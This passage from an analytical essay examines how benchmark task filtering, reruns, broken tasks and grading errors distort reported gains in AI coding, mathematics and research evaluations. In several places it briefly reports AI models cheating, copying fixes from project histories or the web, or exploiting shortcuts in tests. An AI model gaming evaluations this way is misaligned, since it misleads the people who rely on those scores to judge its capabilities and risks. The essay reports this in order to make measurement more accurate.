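Σ *p*(1 − *p*)ᵏ / Σ (1 − *p*)ᵏ,

with both sums taken over all the candidate tasks. The table gives the result for the pool just described and for another in which the model solves half the tasks 10% of the time.

| Failures required | Rerun score, half the tasks at 50% and half at 0% | Rerun score, half the tasks at 10% and half at 0% |
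|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 16.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 of 2 | 10.0% | 4.5% |
| 4 of 4 | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| 8 of 8 | 0.2% | 3.0% |

Extra attempts quickly filter out tasks that the model solves half the time. They are less effective for tasks it solves one time in ten, because it fails all four of four attempts on two thirds of those. The remaining error is only a few points, but it could account for all of a small gain between model generations.

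Using the recorded 0% as the baseline also exaggerates real improvements. Suppose the newer model solves 70% of the time the tasks that the older model solves half the time, and still never solves the others. On all 100 tasks, the score rises from 25% to 35%. On the 75 tasks left after a one-attempt filter, the newer model scores 23% and a rerun of the older model scores 17%, so the gain is about 7 points. An evaluator who kept the recorded 0% would report a gain of 23 points.

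### Fresh runs after selection

The simplest fix is to run the older model again on the remaining tasks and score it only on the new attempts. The luck that affected the selection doesn't affect these attempts, so their average is an unbiased estimate of the older model's pass rate on the hard subset. The newer model doesn't need a second run because its attempts played no part in the selection.

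Filtering on many attempts also helps, but it takes more attempts than filtering once and rerunning the baseline, and it leaves some error. In the pool with half the tasks at 50%, filtering once and rerunning takes about 175 attempts, 100 for the filter and about 75 for the rerun. Requiring four failures takes about 294, even if the evaluator drops each task at its first success. The extra attempts give a harder set, but the evaluator should still rerun the baseline afterwards.

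When several attempts per task already exist, the evaluator can split them instead of running new ones. With the ten attempts per task that Lupidi and colleagues made, for example, the evaluator could use five to select the tasks and the other five to compute the score. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) splits runs by date, using past runs to choose a subset of software engineering tasks and evaluating that subset only on later runs.

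Retiring tasks that a model always solves needs the same care. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving each of 100 tasks on any attempt, and it attempts each task three times. It will solve about 34 of them on all three attempts. If the evaluator retires those, the recorded pass rate on the other 66 will be about 54%, because the retired tasks were the ones where the model got lucky. Rerunning the model on the remaining 66 would again give about 70%.

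### What happens when an unchanged model runs again

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model appears to improve when nothing about it has changed. They used 60 competition mathematics problems, not AI research tasks. Qwen3-8B made 128 attempts at each problem and never solved 25 of them. In a second round of 128 attempts at each, the same model solved seven of those 25 at least once.

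The model solved each of the seven problems only once in 128 attempts, which is a pass rate of about 0.2% across all 25 problems. So 128 attempts had nearly eliminated the effect of selection on chance on the average score. But an evaluator who counted newly solved tasks, those that one model solves at least once and the other never solves, would have credited an unchanged model with 28% of the problems. Across 110 such comparisons of the model with itself, the average was 17.6%.

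Requiring two successes instead of one removed all seven in that comparison, but the average over the 110 comparisons was still 5.8%. Xu and colleagues therefore pooled eleven separate evaluations of the untrained model, giving 1,408 attempts per problem, and tested each problem's later successes against that larger baseline. Only ten problems went unsolved in all 1,408 attempts.

They also point out that a run of failures proves little. After 128 failures, a pass rate as high as 2.3% is still compatible with the data at the usual 95% level. After four failures, the upper limit is 53%.

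The closest evidence on coding agents comes from *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026), a reanalysis of 7,554 runs from SkillsBench. This benchmark tests agents with and without "skills", which are folders of written instructions that an agent can open when it needs them. It compares two conditions for one agent rather than two model generations, but the statistical problem is the same. Each agent had at most three runs per task in each condition.

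For 1,202 of these combinations, Zhang and Long could set aside one run from each condition and use the others to select combinations in which the agent scored at least 80% without skills. In the runs used for selection, skills seemed to lower the score by 16.1 points. In the runs set aside, the difference was 0.5 points, with an interval from −4.0 to +3.1. Luck had inflated the baseline in the first comparison because they selected for success, whereas a filter that keeps tasks a model failed deflates the baseline.

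Selection on chance greatly exaggerated the harm from skills, but some of that harm was probably real. In the combinations selected because skills had seemed to do harm, the apparent loss shrank from 56.2 points to 9.9, and the interval around 9.9 excluded zero.

As a check, they also shuffled the labels "with skills" and "without skills" among the runs of each combination, which removes any real effect, and repeated the analysis. A rule that withheld skills whenever the agent did well without them still appeared to add 4.5 points. A developer comparing two models could similarly shuffle the model names within each task and apply the filter again to see how large a gain noise alone produces.

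In 823 of the 1,421 combinations in the full data, the agent failed every run without skills, so adding skills could not lower its score. Scores also can't fall on any task in a hard subset with a recorded baseline of 0%, so a newer model can't show a loss there even if it is worse than the old one.

### Weaknesses that survive a rerun

Fresh runs remove the effect of luck, but another distortion remains. Suppose models A and B each always solve 50 of 100 tasks and never solve the rest, and 25 of the tasks they solve are the same. Both score 50% on the full set. If the evaluator keeps only the 50 tasks that A fails, A scores 0% on every rerun, while B solves 25 of them and scores 50%. Filtering on B's failures instead would give A the same lead.

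The hard subset reflects the selecting model's particular weaknesses. A newer model with different weaknesses will score much higher on it, even if it is no better overall, while one that has inherited the old weaknesses will fail many of the same tasks. The effect on a comparison between a developer's own generations is therefore hard to predict. The filter lowers the older model's score, which inflates the gain, but it may lower the successor's score as well. In that case, a rival's model of equal ability would score higher than the successor.

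Avoiding this distortion requires filtering the tasks differently, either with a third model outside the comparison or with a pool large enough that no single model has much effect on which tasks are kept. Four studies give some idea of how large the distortion is, but they use exam questions, language tasks and requests that a model should refuse, not AI research tasks.

### What the selecting models lose

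In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used seven models to filter 2,665 multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Taiwan. They dropped a question only if all seven answered it correctly, which left 1,696. To test the filter, they repeated the selection with six models at a time and scored the seventh on the questions that remained.

For the six models whose results Huang and colleagues list, the table compares each model's score when it was left out of the selection with its score on the published set, which was selected partly using its answers. The second column follows from the sizes of the two sets, because including a model in the selection can only add questions that it alone got wrong.

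| Model | Questions that only this model failed | Score when left out | Score when included | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 17 | 75.4% | 74.6% | 0.8 |
| gemma-4-31B | 63 | 61.3% | 59.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 97 | 56.3% | 53.1% | 3.2 |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 53 | 56.1% | 54.3% | 1.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74 | 54.2% | 51.8% | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 191 | 52.9% | 46.9% | 6.0 |

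Taking part in the filtering lowers every model's score, and the weakest model's score falls most. Llama alone failed 191 of the questions, or 11% of the published set, while the other six models solved them. A model from outside the pool that was only as able as Llama would probably solve many of them too, and each success would look like progress over Llama.

The figures can't show how much of the loss is luck. The scores are consistent with using a single set of recorded answers for both selection and scoring, since 796 correct answers is 52.9% of 1,505 questions and 46.9% of 1,696. Llama might get some of the 191 questions right on another attempt.

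A comparison with an outside model shows the same handicap. On all 2,665 questions, gemma-4-31B scored 73.9% and Qwen3.8-27B, which took no part in the selection, scored 72.0%. On the filtered set, both scored 59.0%. Huang and colleagues read the tie as a sign that the filter preserves the order of neighbouring models. But the filter dropped only questions that gemma-4 had answered correctly, and its whole lead of about 50 questions came from those.

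Even so, this filter is mild, because it keeps a question if any one of seven models fails it. Each model is therefore penalized only for failures that no other model shares. When a single model does the filtering, only the questions it failed remain.

### One filtering model and a stronger newcomer

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used a single model to clean a bank of 11,990 exam questions for Ukrainian judges. The aim was to remove shortcuts, not to select for difficulty. Some four-option questions can be answered from the options alone, because only one option reads like real law. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, only the options in eight random orders, and dropped a question if the model chose correctly at least five times.

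This left 8,128 questions. With the question text hidden, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the filter had kept questions on which Haiku's preferred option was wrong. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, scored 51.5% in the same test, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32.0%. The other ten models scored within about 1.5 points of what they would have scored just by favouring certain answer positions as they usually do.

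So stronger models could still use the shortcuts that Haiku couldn't. This finding doesn't apply directly to difficulty filters, because a question without a shortcut can be easy when the model can read it. GPT-5.6 answered 95.8% of the kept questions correctly when it saw them in full.

The scores with the question visible are more relevant to score gains, though they come from a sample of 600 questions and are uncertain by 5 to 7 points for many models. Haiku scored 57.5% on the kept questions and 80.5% on the dropped ones, while GPT-5.6 scored about 96% on both. Filtering widened the gap between the two models from about 31 points, calculated by weighting the kept and dropped questions by their shares of the full bank, to 38.

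Most of the extra seven points probably come from removing questions that were easy for most models, as the averaging identity predicts, and not from weaknesses specific to Haiku, the model used as the filter. The gap between Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 also grew, from about 17 points to 22, even though Sonnet did no filtering.

### Do relatives of the filtering model suffer too?

The clearest evidence that this filtering distorts the comparison is from 2021, when language models were much smaller. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues filtered four language datasets with each of 18 models. Two of the datasets test whether one sentence follows from another, and the other two test common-sense reasoning.

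Their filter used a model's internal representation of each question to train many simple classifiers on random portions of the training data. It dropped the test questions that most classifiers answered correctly, then repeated the process on the rest. This differs from simply keeping the questions that the model got wrong. Phang and colleagues then evaluated separately trained versions of all 18 models on each filtered set.

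A model that shared its base model with the filter usually fell several places in the ranking, and no such model rose. The weakest ones were already too low to fall. Bad luck in one run can't easily explain this, because the evaluated model had undergone its own training and the results were averaged over repeated runs. The model and the filter seem to have inherited the same weaknesses from their common base.

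The legal exam questions do not show a comparable penalty for models from the same developer. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 both come from Anthropic. With the question hidden, Sonnet scored 41 points lower on the kept questions than on the dropped ones, but models from Amazon, Alibaba and DeepSeek had nearly the same gap. Sonnet chose the same option as Haiku on 42% of the kept questions, less often than most of the other models did.

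Ovcharov did find that models which agreed more with Haiku tended to lose more from the filter. The correlation was 0.89 across twelve models, but it fell to 0.58 without one model that hardly used the options. If the pattern is real, sharing a developer matters less than tending to choose the same answers. The Taiwan results also suggest this, since gemma-3 kept its place among models of similar ability when its successor, gemma-4, helped select the questions and gemma-3 did not.

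These findings can be reconciled. The models that lost rank in 2021 started from the same base model as the filter, whereas Haiku and Sonnet are different models from the same developer. A successor made by training the older model further would resemble the 2021 case, and one trained from scratch might resemble the legal one. A reader who doesn't know how a successor was made can't tell which result is more relevant.

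Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked directly for a family effect in *JMedEthicBench*, which tests whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese. They kept a request if at least two of five filtering models refused it. Because a refusal counts as a success, any bias would favour relatives of the filtering models rather than penalize them.

The 15 models from the five filtering families averaged about 1.1 points higher on a ten-point safety scale than three unrelated models. A rank test gave no evidence of a difference (*p* = 0.30), but the 95% interval from resampling (0.03 to 2.11) just excluded zero. With only three models for comparison, neither result is strong evidence.

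Liu and colleagues argue that scores differ between model families because the families differ in safety. The Claude and GPT models scored well above the three unrelated models, the Qwen models scored about the same as those three, and the Gemini and DeepSeek models scored below them. Claude Sonnet 4, the only evaluated model that had done some of the filtering, scored 9.06, below Claude Opus 4.1 at 9.36. This makes a large bias unlikely, but Opus may be the safer model, in which case Sonnet could have gained a small advantage from the filtering and still scored lower. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a remaining effect.

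### When the order of the models changes

The studies also disagree about whether filtering changes model rankings. In the 2021 study, the order of the 18 models depended heavily on which of them was used for filtering, especially on the two datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another. In the Taiwan study, the order on the filtered questions almost matched the order on the full set. Huang and colleagues describe the match as complete, but Gemma-3-27B is 0.2 points ahead of Nemotron in their left-out scores and 0.8 points behind it on the full set.

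The severity of the filter probably explains much of the difference. On one of the 2021 datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and all were within about ten points of one another. With scores this close, small differences are enough to move a model several places in the ranking, as Phang and colleagues note. The Taiwan filter kept 64% of the questions, and the listed models' scores spanned nearly 28 points.

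A model-failure filter on AI research tasks could resemble either study, depending on how many models it uses and how many of them must fail. Phang and colleagues recommend evaluating a wide range of models and not using the filtering model to measure how difficult the resulting set is. Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different developers and accepting that fewer questions will remain. Following this advice requires many long runs when each attempt at a research task takes a day, but an evaluator who already has results from other models can apply it without new runs.

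Filtering with more models would not solve another problem, found in 2021. In the two datasets with individual human labels, stronger filters kept more of the questions on which annotators had disagreed. Some of those questions may be truly difficult, but others may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct, and a filter based only on failures does not separate them.

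## How many of the remaining hard tasks are broken?

A model fails almost all broken tasks but only some working ones. A filter that keeps only the tasks a model fails therefore keeps nearly all the broken tasks and drops many of the working ones. A more capable model solves more of the working tasks, so the filter drops more of them.

Suppose that 25 of 500 tasks are broken. A model that solves 90% of the sound tasks fails about 72 tasks in all, and 34% of those are broken. A model that solves 95% of the sound tasks fails about 49, and 51% of those are broken.

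| Share of sound tasks solved | Score on all 500 tasks | Tasks failed | Share of failures that are broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 262 | 10% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 120 | 21% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 72 | 34% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 49 | 51% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 30 | 84% |

In general, if a share *b* of the tasks is broken and the model solves a share *s* of the sound ones, the broken share of its failures is

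*b* / [*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*)].

Keeping only tasks that the model fails repeatedly screens out unlucky failures, but it also raises the share of broken tasks. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of solving each sound task on any attempt. After one attempt at each task, 34% of the tasks it failed are broken, as before. If the evaluator gives the model two attempts and keeps only the tasks it failed both times, about five sound tasks remain alongside the 25 broken ones, so 84% are broken.

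Retiring solved tasks also concentrates broken tasks, because tasks that no model can pass stay in the set. A pass-rate band removes most broken tasks, because their pass rates are near zero. A human-time filter concentrates broken tasks only if long tasks are broken more often than short ones. They may well be, since fewer long tasks than short ones survived OpenAI's quality review for SWE-bench Verified.

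### A ceiling below 100%

With 25 broken tasks, even a perfect model scores only 95% on the full set. If one model solves 95% of the sound tasks and its successor solves 99%, the score rises by 3.8 points, from 90.3% to 94.1%. The successor has closed 80% of the gap to the highest possible score, but a reader who takes 100% as the maximum would calculate about 40%.

The highest possible score is much lower on a hard subset. Suppose the evaluator keeps the 72 tasks failed by the model that solves 90% of the sound ones. Only about 47 of these are sound, so a perfect model would score 66%. A newer model that solves half of those 47 would score 33%, and a reader could easily conclude that it still can't solve two thirds of the hard tasks.

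The practical ceiling on scores depends on how many tasks are broken, and only an audit can establish that number. The best documented audits cover coding and mathematics benchmarks, not AI research evaluations.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and picked the tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they raised.

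The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests required details of the code that a correct solution didn't need. For example, the tests for one task from Pylint, a Python code checker, import a function named `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions this name, so a working solution that uses a different one fails immediately. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify. One of these came from a code change that fixed three separate problems in a mathematics library. The tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

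All 82 had passed OpenAI's quality review of 2024. Reviewing tasks before any strong model has attempted them evidently misses a good deal.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. The news site The Decoder reported it as the share of the whole benchmark, which would mean 297 broken tasks and a maximum score of about 41%, but the best models were already scoring 80.9%. If the tasks outside the audit are sound, the 82 broken tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, and the maximum score is 83.6%.

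In the six months before the audit, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. That six-point gain is about a quarter of the possible improvement if the maximum score is 100%, but more than two thirds if the maximum is 83.6%. If 83.6% is the real maximum, models had already solved nearly all the sound tasks, and progress looked slow only because few were left.

The model could also have gained the same six points by using information missing from the task descriptions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release notes. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so if earlier models had solved none of them, this kind of information could produce a six-point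 gain by itself. OpenAI gives no such count for the earlier models, so separating the two explanations would require task-level results.

Claude Mythos Preview has since scored above this apparent ceiling. Anthropic reported 93.9%, or about 470 tasks, but only 418 lie outside the 82 that the reviewers faulted, so the model must have passed at least 51 of the 82. "Broken" in this audit covers tasks that are extremely difficult to pass as well as impossible ones, and a model can pass some of them if it has seen the original fix or guesses the expected name. A score above the apparent ceiling is therefore a reason to suspect exposure to the answers, though not proof of it.

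### SWE-bench Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, after the audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter checked the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. AI agents with access to each task's code investigated it several times, and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 tasks broken (27.4%). Separately, five engineers reviewed each task, and they found 249 broken (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

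Part of that 30% has no effect on the ceiling, because OpenAI also counted tasks that raise scores because their tests check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. These make up 4.1% of the benchmark in the agent review and 9.4% in the engineers' review. Without them, the two reviews give similar counts of tasks that are unfair to the model, about 170 and 180, and the ceiling would be 75% to 77%.

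The best score of 80.3% is also above that ceiling. Hyrax (2026) gives some second-hand evidence about why. It reports that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, examined Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs on this benchmark and found that in 63% of them the model had looked up the fix in the project's history or on the web. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, just under the ceiling. The score would have fallen much further if the model had needed all those lookups, so it could apparently have solved most of those tasks without them. Restricting internet access may also have blocked legitimate uses, such as reading documentation.

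Nobody in OpenAI's audit reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. If one in twenty of those is broken, that adds about 22 broken tasks.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI reviewed every problem in its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, not just those that models failed. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a full human review, Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the original problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. OpenAI funded the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it.

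The hardest problems had a slightly lower error rate than the rest. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of 50 problems (38%) in Tier 4, the research-level part, and 128 of 300 (43%) in the easier tiers. Errors were common at every level, which suggests that the high rate in the SWE-bench Verified audit came largely from looking only at failures.

If each of those 19 errors caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored 62% on the old Tier 4. GPT-5.5 now scores about 75% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder, which is already above that maximum. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a secondary account, reports that the corrections raised all models' scores but left the rankings mostly unchanged.

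Most of a very large gain remains after this kind of correction, but the same can't be assumed of a five-point gain. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, and Anthropic's later Claude Fable 5 scores 88% on the corrected version. Even if the earlier score comes from the old version, and Opus 4.5 failed every faulty problem, it would have scored at most 16% on the sound ones, so the errors can't explain most of the rise.

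### CORE-Bench Hard and OPQA

CORE-Bench Hard is closer to AI research than the coding and mathematics sets. An agent receives the code and data from a published paper in computer science, social science or medicine. It has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. The team that built the benchmark also runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and describes what happened to the benchmark's scores in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

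Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the team's own scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold. Nicholas Carlini, who had run the Claude Code test, then pointed out grading errors. The team checked the model's answers by hand, and the score rose to 95%.

Some of the errors came from the grading rule. To allow for random variation, the team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval calculated from those runs. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the interval had no width, so a correct answer with a tiny rounding difference was marked wrong. Other questions had more than one valid interpretation, but the grader accepted only one. These problems affected eight tasks. The team removed a ninth because the paper's code downloads data from a web address that no longer works.

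The agent scored 78%, which is 35 of 45 tasks, so it had ten recorded failures. After the regrading, it had 42 successes in 44 tasks. Of the ten failures, one was on the removed task, seven became successes, and two were real. (The agent had presumably already passed the eighth regraded task.) Eight of the ten failures were therefore on broken tasks, although only nine of the 45 tasks were broken.

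*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* also explains why no one noticed the grading flaws earlier. When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, and the flaws were much less apparent. By the formula above, only about a quarter of such an agent's failures would have been on the nine broken tasks. Stronger agents also found correct methods that the team had not anticipated, and the grader rejected those methods.

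For tasks drawn directly from AI research, the only evidence is one sentence that gives no numbers. OpenAI used a set of research questions called OPQA in its tests for AI self-improvement. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that a review found some of the problems "not solvable under test conditions", and that this made the overall results harder to interpret. OpenAI replaced OPQA with other evaluations, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the explanation.

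OpenAI doesn't say how many problems were unsolvable or why. A problem might, for example, depend on a file the model couldn't open. Without the number, readers can't correct the scores OpenAI published earlier. If a quarter of the problems were unsolvable, each published score and each gain would be a third larger after correction.

### Graders that accept too much

The opposite error is a grader that accepts a wrong or incomplete solution. The low-coverage tests in SWE-bench Pro can do this, and TauBench, a test of agents, for a time counted empty responses as successes. A model can also reach a correct solution in a way the evaluator did not intend. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. METR found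 frequent cheating, a related problem, when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol.

A filter that keeps only the tasks a model fails will remove a task with a shortcut only if that model finds the shortcut. Otherwise the task stays in the hard subset, and a newer model may use the shortcut to pass it. Suppose a hard subset has 50 tasks, of which 35 are sound, ten are broken and five accept a shortcut. The older model, which was used for filtering, fails all 50. The newer one solves seven of the sound tasks and passes all five shortcut tasks, so it scores 24%. It would score 14% if the shortcut passes counted as failures, and 20% if only the sound tasks were scored.

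In this example the two errors nearly cancel by luck. Broken tasks shrink a gain in proportion to their number, while shortcuts add to it by an amount that depends on how good the newer model is at finding them. A developer who fixes only one kind of error can make the score less accurate.

### Repairing a set after seeing the failures

Most of these repairs began with tasks that a model had failed. This is efficient because most broken tasks are among the failures, but correcting only failed tasks can raise the score but not lower it.

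Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks. Auditors examine the 100 failures and remove 60 because the tasks are broken, which raises the score from 80% to 400 out of 440, or 90.9%. They then examine a random 100 of the 400 passes and find five incomplete solutions that the grader accepted. That suggests about 20 such passes in all, and counting them as failures lowers the score to 380 out of 440, or 86.4%. Auditing only the failures therefore overstated the score by 4.5 points, which is as large as the gain between many model generations. Because the sample of passes is small, the corrected score could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 89%.

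Reviewers also make mistakes, and if they audit only a model's failures, those mistakes inflate its score. The model in the earlier example solves 90% of the sound tasks in a set with 25 broken ones. If reviewers look only at its failures and wrongly reject a tenth of the sound tasks they see, they remove about five tasks that the model couldn't do, and its score on the remaining tasks rises to 90.9%. If they review every task with the same error rate, they remove solved and failed tasks in proportion, and the score stays at 90%. Reviewing every task prevents the bias only if the reviewers don't know which tasks the model failed, because someone who knows that a strong model failed a task may look harder for a fault in it.

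When OpenAI reviewed SWE-bench Pro, its engineers judged tasks from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they read the automated analysis. But they saw only flagged tasks, and the filter that flagged them had used the models' attempts. Adding a random sample of unflagged tasks, without telling the engineers which were which, would have shown how many broken tasks the filter missed and how often the engineers judged sound tasks to be broken.

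Correcting only one model's score distorts a comparison between models the most. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, Opus 4.5 has an automatic score of 77.8% and a hand-validated score of 95.5%, while every other model has only an automatic score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also run with Claude Code, scored 62.2%, or 28 of 45 tasks. Opus leads by 15.6 points when both scores are automatic, but by 33 points when its validated score is compared with Sonnet's automatic one.

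Neither figure is a fair comparison. If Sonnet was marked as failing all eight regraded tasks but its answers were correct, its score would be 36 of 44, or 81.8%. If regrading would not have raised its score, it would have 28 of 44, or 63.6%. The fair lead is between about 14 and 32 percentage points, assuming that the automatic passes are right. Grading Sonnet's saved answers to those eight tasks by hand would show where in that range the lead falls.

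The CORE-Bench team also has a second set of papers, which it held back until an agent passed 80%. It can correct its grading rules on the first set and then apply them to papers that had no part in the correction. But the new papers will have their own grading errors, so someone still has to check a sample of the passes and failures by hand.

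## What do the published gains on AI research tasks show?

When OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, it revised the evaluations it uses to judge whether a model could speed up AI research. One of the old evaluations was saturated, and another, OPQA, contained the unsolvable problems mentioned above. OpenAI wanted the new suite to capture "realistic, end-to-end tasks that newer models can attempt". Its five parts cover debugging, kernel writing, faster training, post-training (the later stages of training a model) and machine learning competitions. OpenAI used the same suite for its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

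### Forty-one research bugs

In the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, a model has to find and fix 41 bugs that occurred in OpenAI's own research experiments. Experienced researchers needed hours to days to solve them. OpenAI expects that debugging may improve before other research abilities do, because much of it is searching through large amounts of information and it requires no new infrastructure.

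OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports a score of 50% for GPT-5.5 and 68.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, which is a gain of 18.3 points. OpenAI's later system card reports 78.05% for Astra, about 9.8 points above Sol.

Each bug is worth 2.4 points. Astra's score matches 32 of 41 bugs and Sol's matches 28, so the second gain is four bugs. GPT-5.5's 50% would be 20.5 bugs, so OpenAI must have averaged several attempts or given partial credit for at least that model. The evaluation also includes six tasks that require the model to rediscover misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments without knowing what to look for. A single run over 47 tasks could not produce Sol's 68.3% or Astra's 78.05%, so the six are probably among the 41 or left out of the score.

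The selection rule is a human-time filter based on the time researchers actually spent, which is better evidence than the estimates for SWE-bench Verified. But a researcher may spend two days on a bug because their first guess was wrong, when a colleague would have found it in an hour. Selecting bugs that took a long time therefore includes some where the researcher was just unlucky, much as a model-failure filter keeps tasks that a model failed by chance. This doesn't bias the gap between two models, because neither model's luck affected the selection, but it can make the tasks look harder than they are.

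"Hours to days" is also a wide range. OpenAI doesn't report separate scores for bugs that took hours and bugs that took days, so Astra's four extra bugs could all be ones that took hours.

Neither system card mentions dropping bugs that earlier models had solved. A strict filter that dropped every bug a recent model could solve is unlikely, since GPT-5.5 would then have scored near zero instead of 50%. OpenAI may have filtered on a much older model, or researchers may have proposed mainly bugs that their coding tools had missed. The set probably stayed the same between Sol and Astra, because both cards describe it in the same words and give the same number of bugs.

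OpenAI does disclose a filter of this kind for a cybersecurity evaluation in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the system card for revised versions of the models. It chose 63 hacking challenges on which an earlier model, GPT-5.3 Codex, had a low success rate even with a lot of computing power. The August version of Sol scored 97.06%, and OpenAI calls the set saturated. Readers know that the challenges were hard for GPT-5.3 Codex, so they can expect that model to look weak on them. OpenAI did not run the AI research evaluations on the August models because it judged those models similar to the July ones.

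### Did the debugging gains slow down?

The second gain is about half the first in points. The gains are closer in log-odds, the scale used earlier to allow for ceilings, at 0.77 and 0.50. This conversion is only approximate because the score is an average over bugs of unequal difficulty.

Broken tasks could account for the remaining difference between the two steps. A bug report from an old experiment could easily lack a file or a log that the original researcher had. If four of the 41 bugs were unsolvable, the models' scores on the other 37 would be 55%, 76% and 86%, and the two steps would be 0.92 and 0.72 units. If seven were unsolvable, the steps would be 1.12 and 1.23 units, and the second would be larger. The published scores therefore don't show that progress on debugging slowed.

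The same uncertainty affects the risk assessment. OpenAI reports that Astra is below its indicative threshold for High, a capability level that would call for stronger safeguards. Astra has nine bugs left to solve, so reaching the threshold would take between one and nine more. If the threshold were 90%, for example, a model would have to solve 37 bugs, and no model could do so if five of the bugs were unsolvable.

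Some evidence from outside the test set suggests that the debugging gains are real. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how its researchers use coding agents, attendance fell during 2026 at the office hours several teams held to help colleagues fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. These declines are what one would expect if agents were getting better at the kind of problem in the test, but they don't show how much better Sol is than GPT-5.5.

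### The combined index

OpenAI also combines its results into an RSI (recursive self-improvement) Index, named for the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. Sol scores 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on this index. The launch page also has results for Terra and Luna, two smaller and cheaper models of the same generation as Sol.

| Evaluation | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Gain, GPT-5.5 to Sol | Terra | Luna |
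|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | 41 | 50% | 68.3% | 18.3 points | 67.8% | 50.8% |
| KernelGen 1P | not stated | 29.3% | 61.1% | 31.8 points | 49.2% | 22.4% |
| NanoGPT | 1 | 2.65% | 9.69% | 7.0 points | 14.5% | 1.66% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 12 | 38.8% | 50.3% | 11.5 points | 51.5% | 29.6% |
| RSI Index | | 41.7% | 57.9% | 16.2 points | 56.3% | 41.9% |

OpenAI also tested the older model on the new suite, so the change of tasks did not create the gain by itself. But OpenAI wanted tasks that newer models can attempt, and this probably made the gain larger, because such tasks tend to avoid floor and ceiling effects.

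The rows measure quite different things. In KernelGen 1P, the model writes kernels for OpenAI's own hardware and has to make them correct and faster than a baseline. This row has the largest gain, and it would account for almost half of the combined gain if the four parts in the table had equal weight.

In NanoGPT, the agent has one GPU and must train a small language model to a target quality as fast as possible. The score is the share of the baseline's training time that the agent saves, and an attempt that saves nothing scores zero. If the baseline took 60 minutes, GPT-5.5 would cut it to about 58 on average, Sol to about 54, and the best human solution, which scores 72.38%, to less than 17. Sol's average of 9.69% could come from saving about a tenth of the time on every attempt, or from saving half on one attempt in five and nothing on the others.

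Terra, the cheaper model, unexpectedly scores 14.5% on this task, almost five points higher than Sol. The gain from GPT-5.5 to Sol is only seven points. Perhaps Terra really is better at this task, but without confidence intervals it's hard to know how much either difference means.

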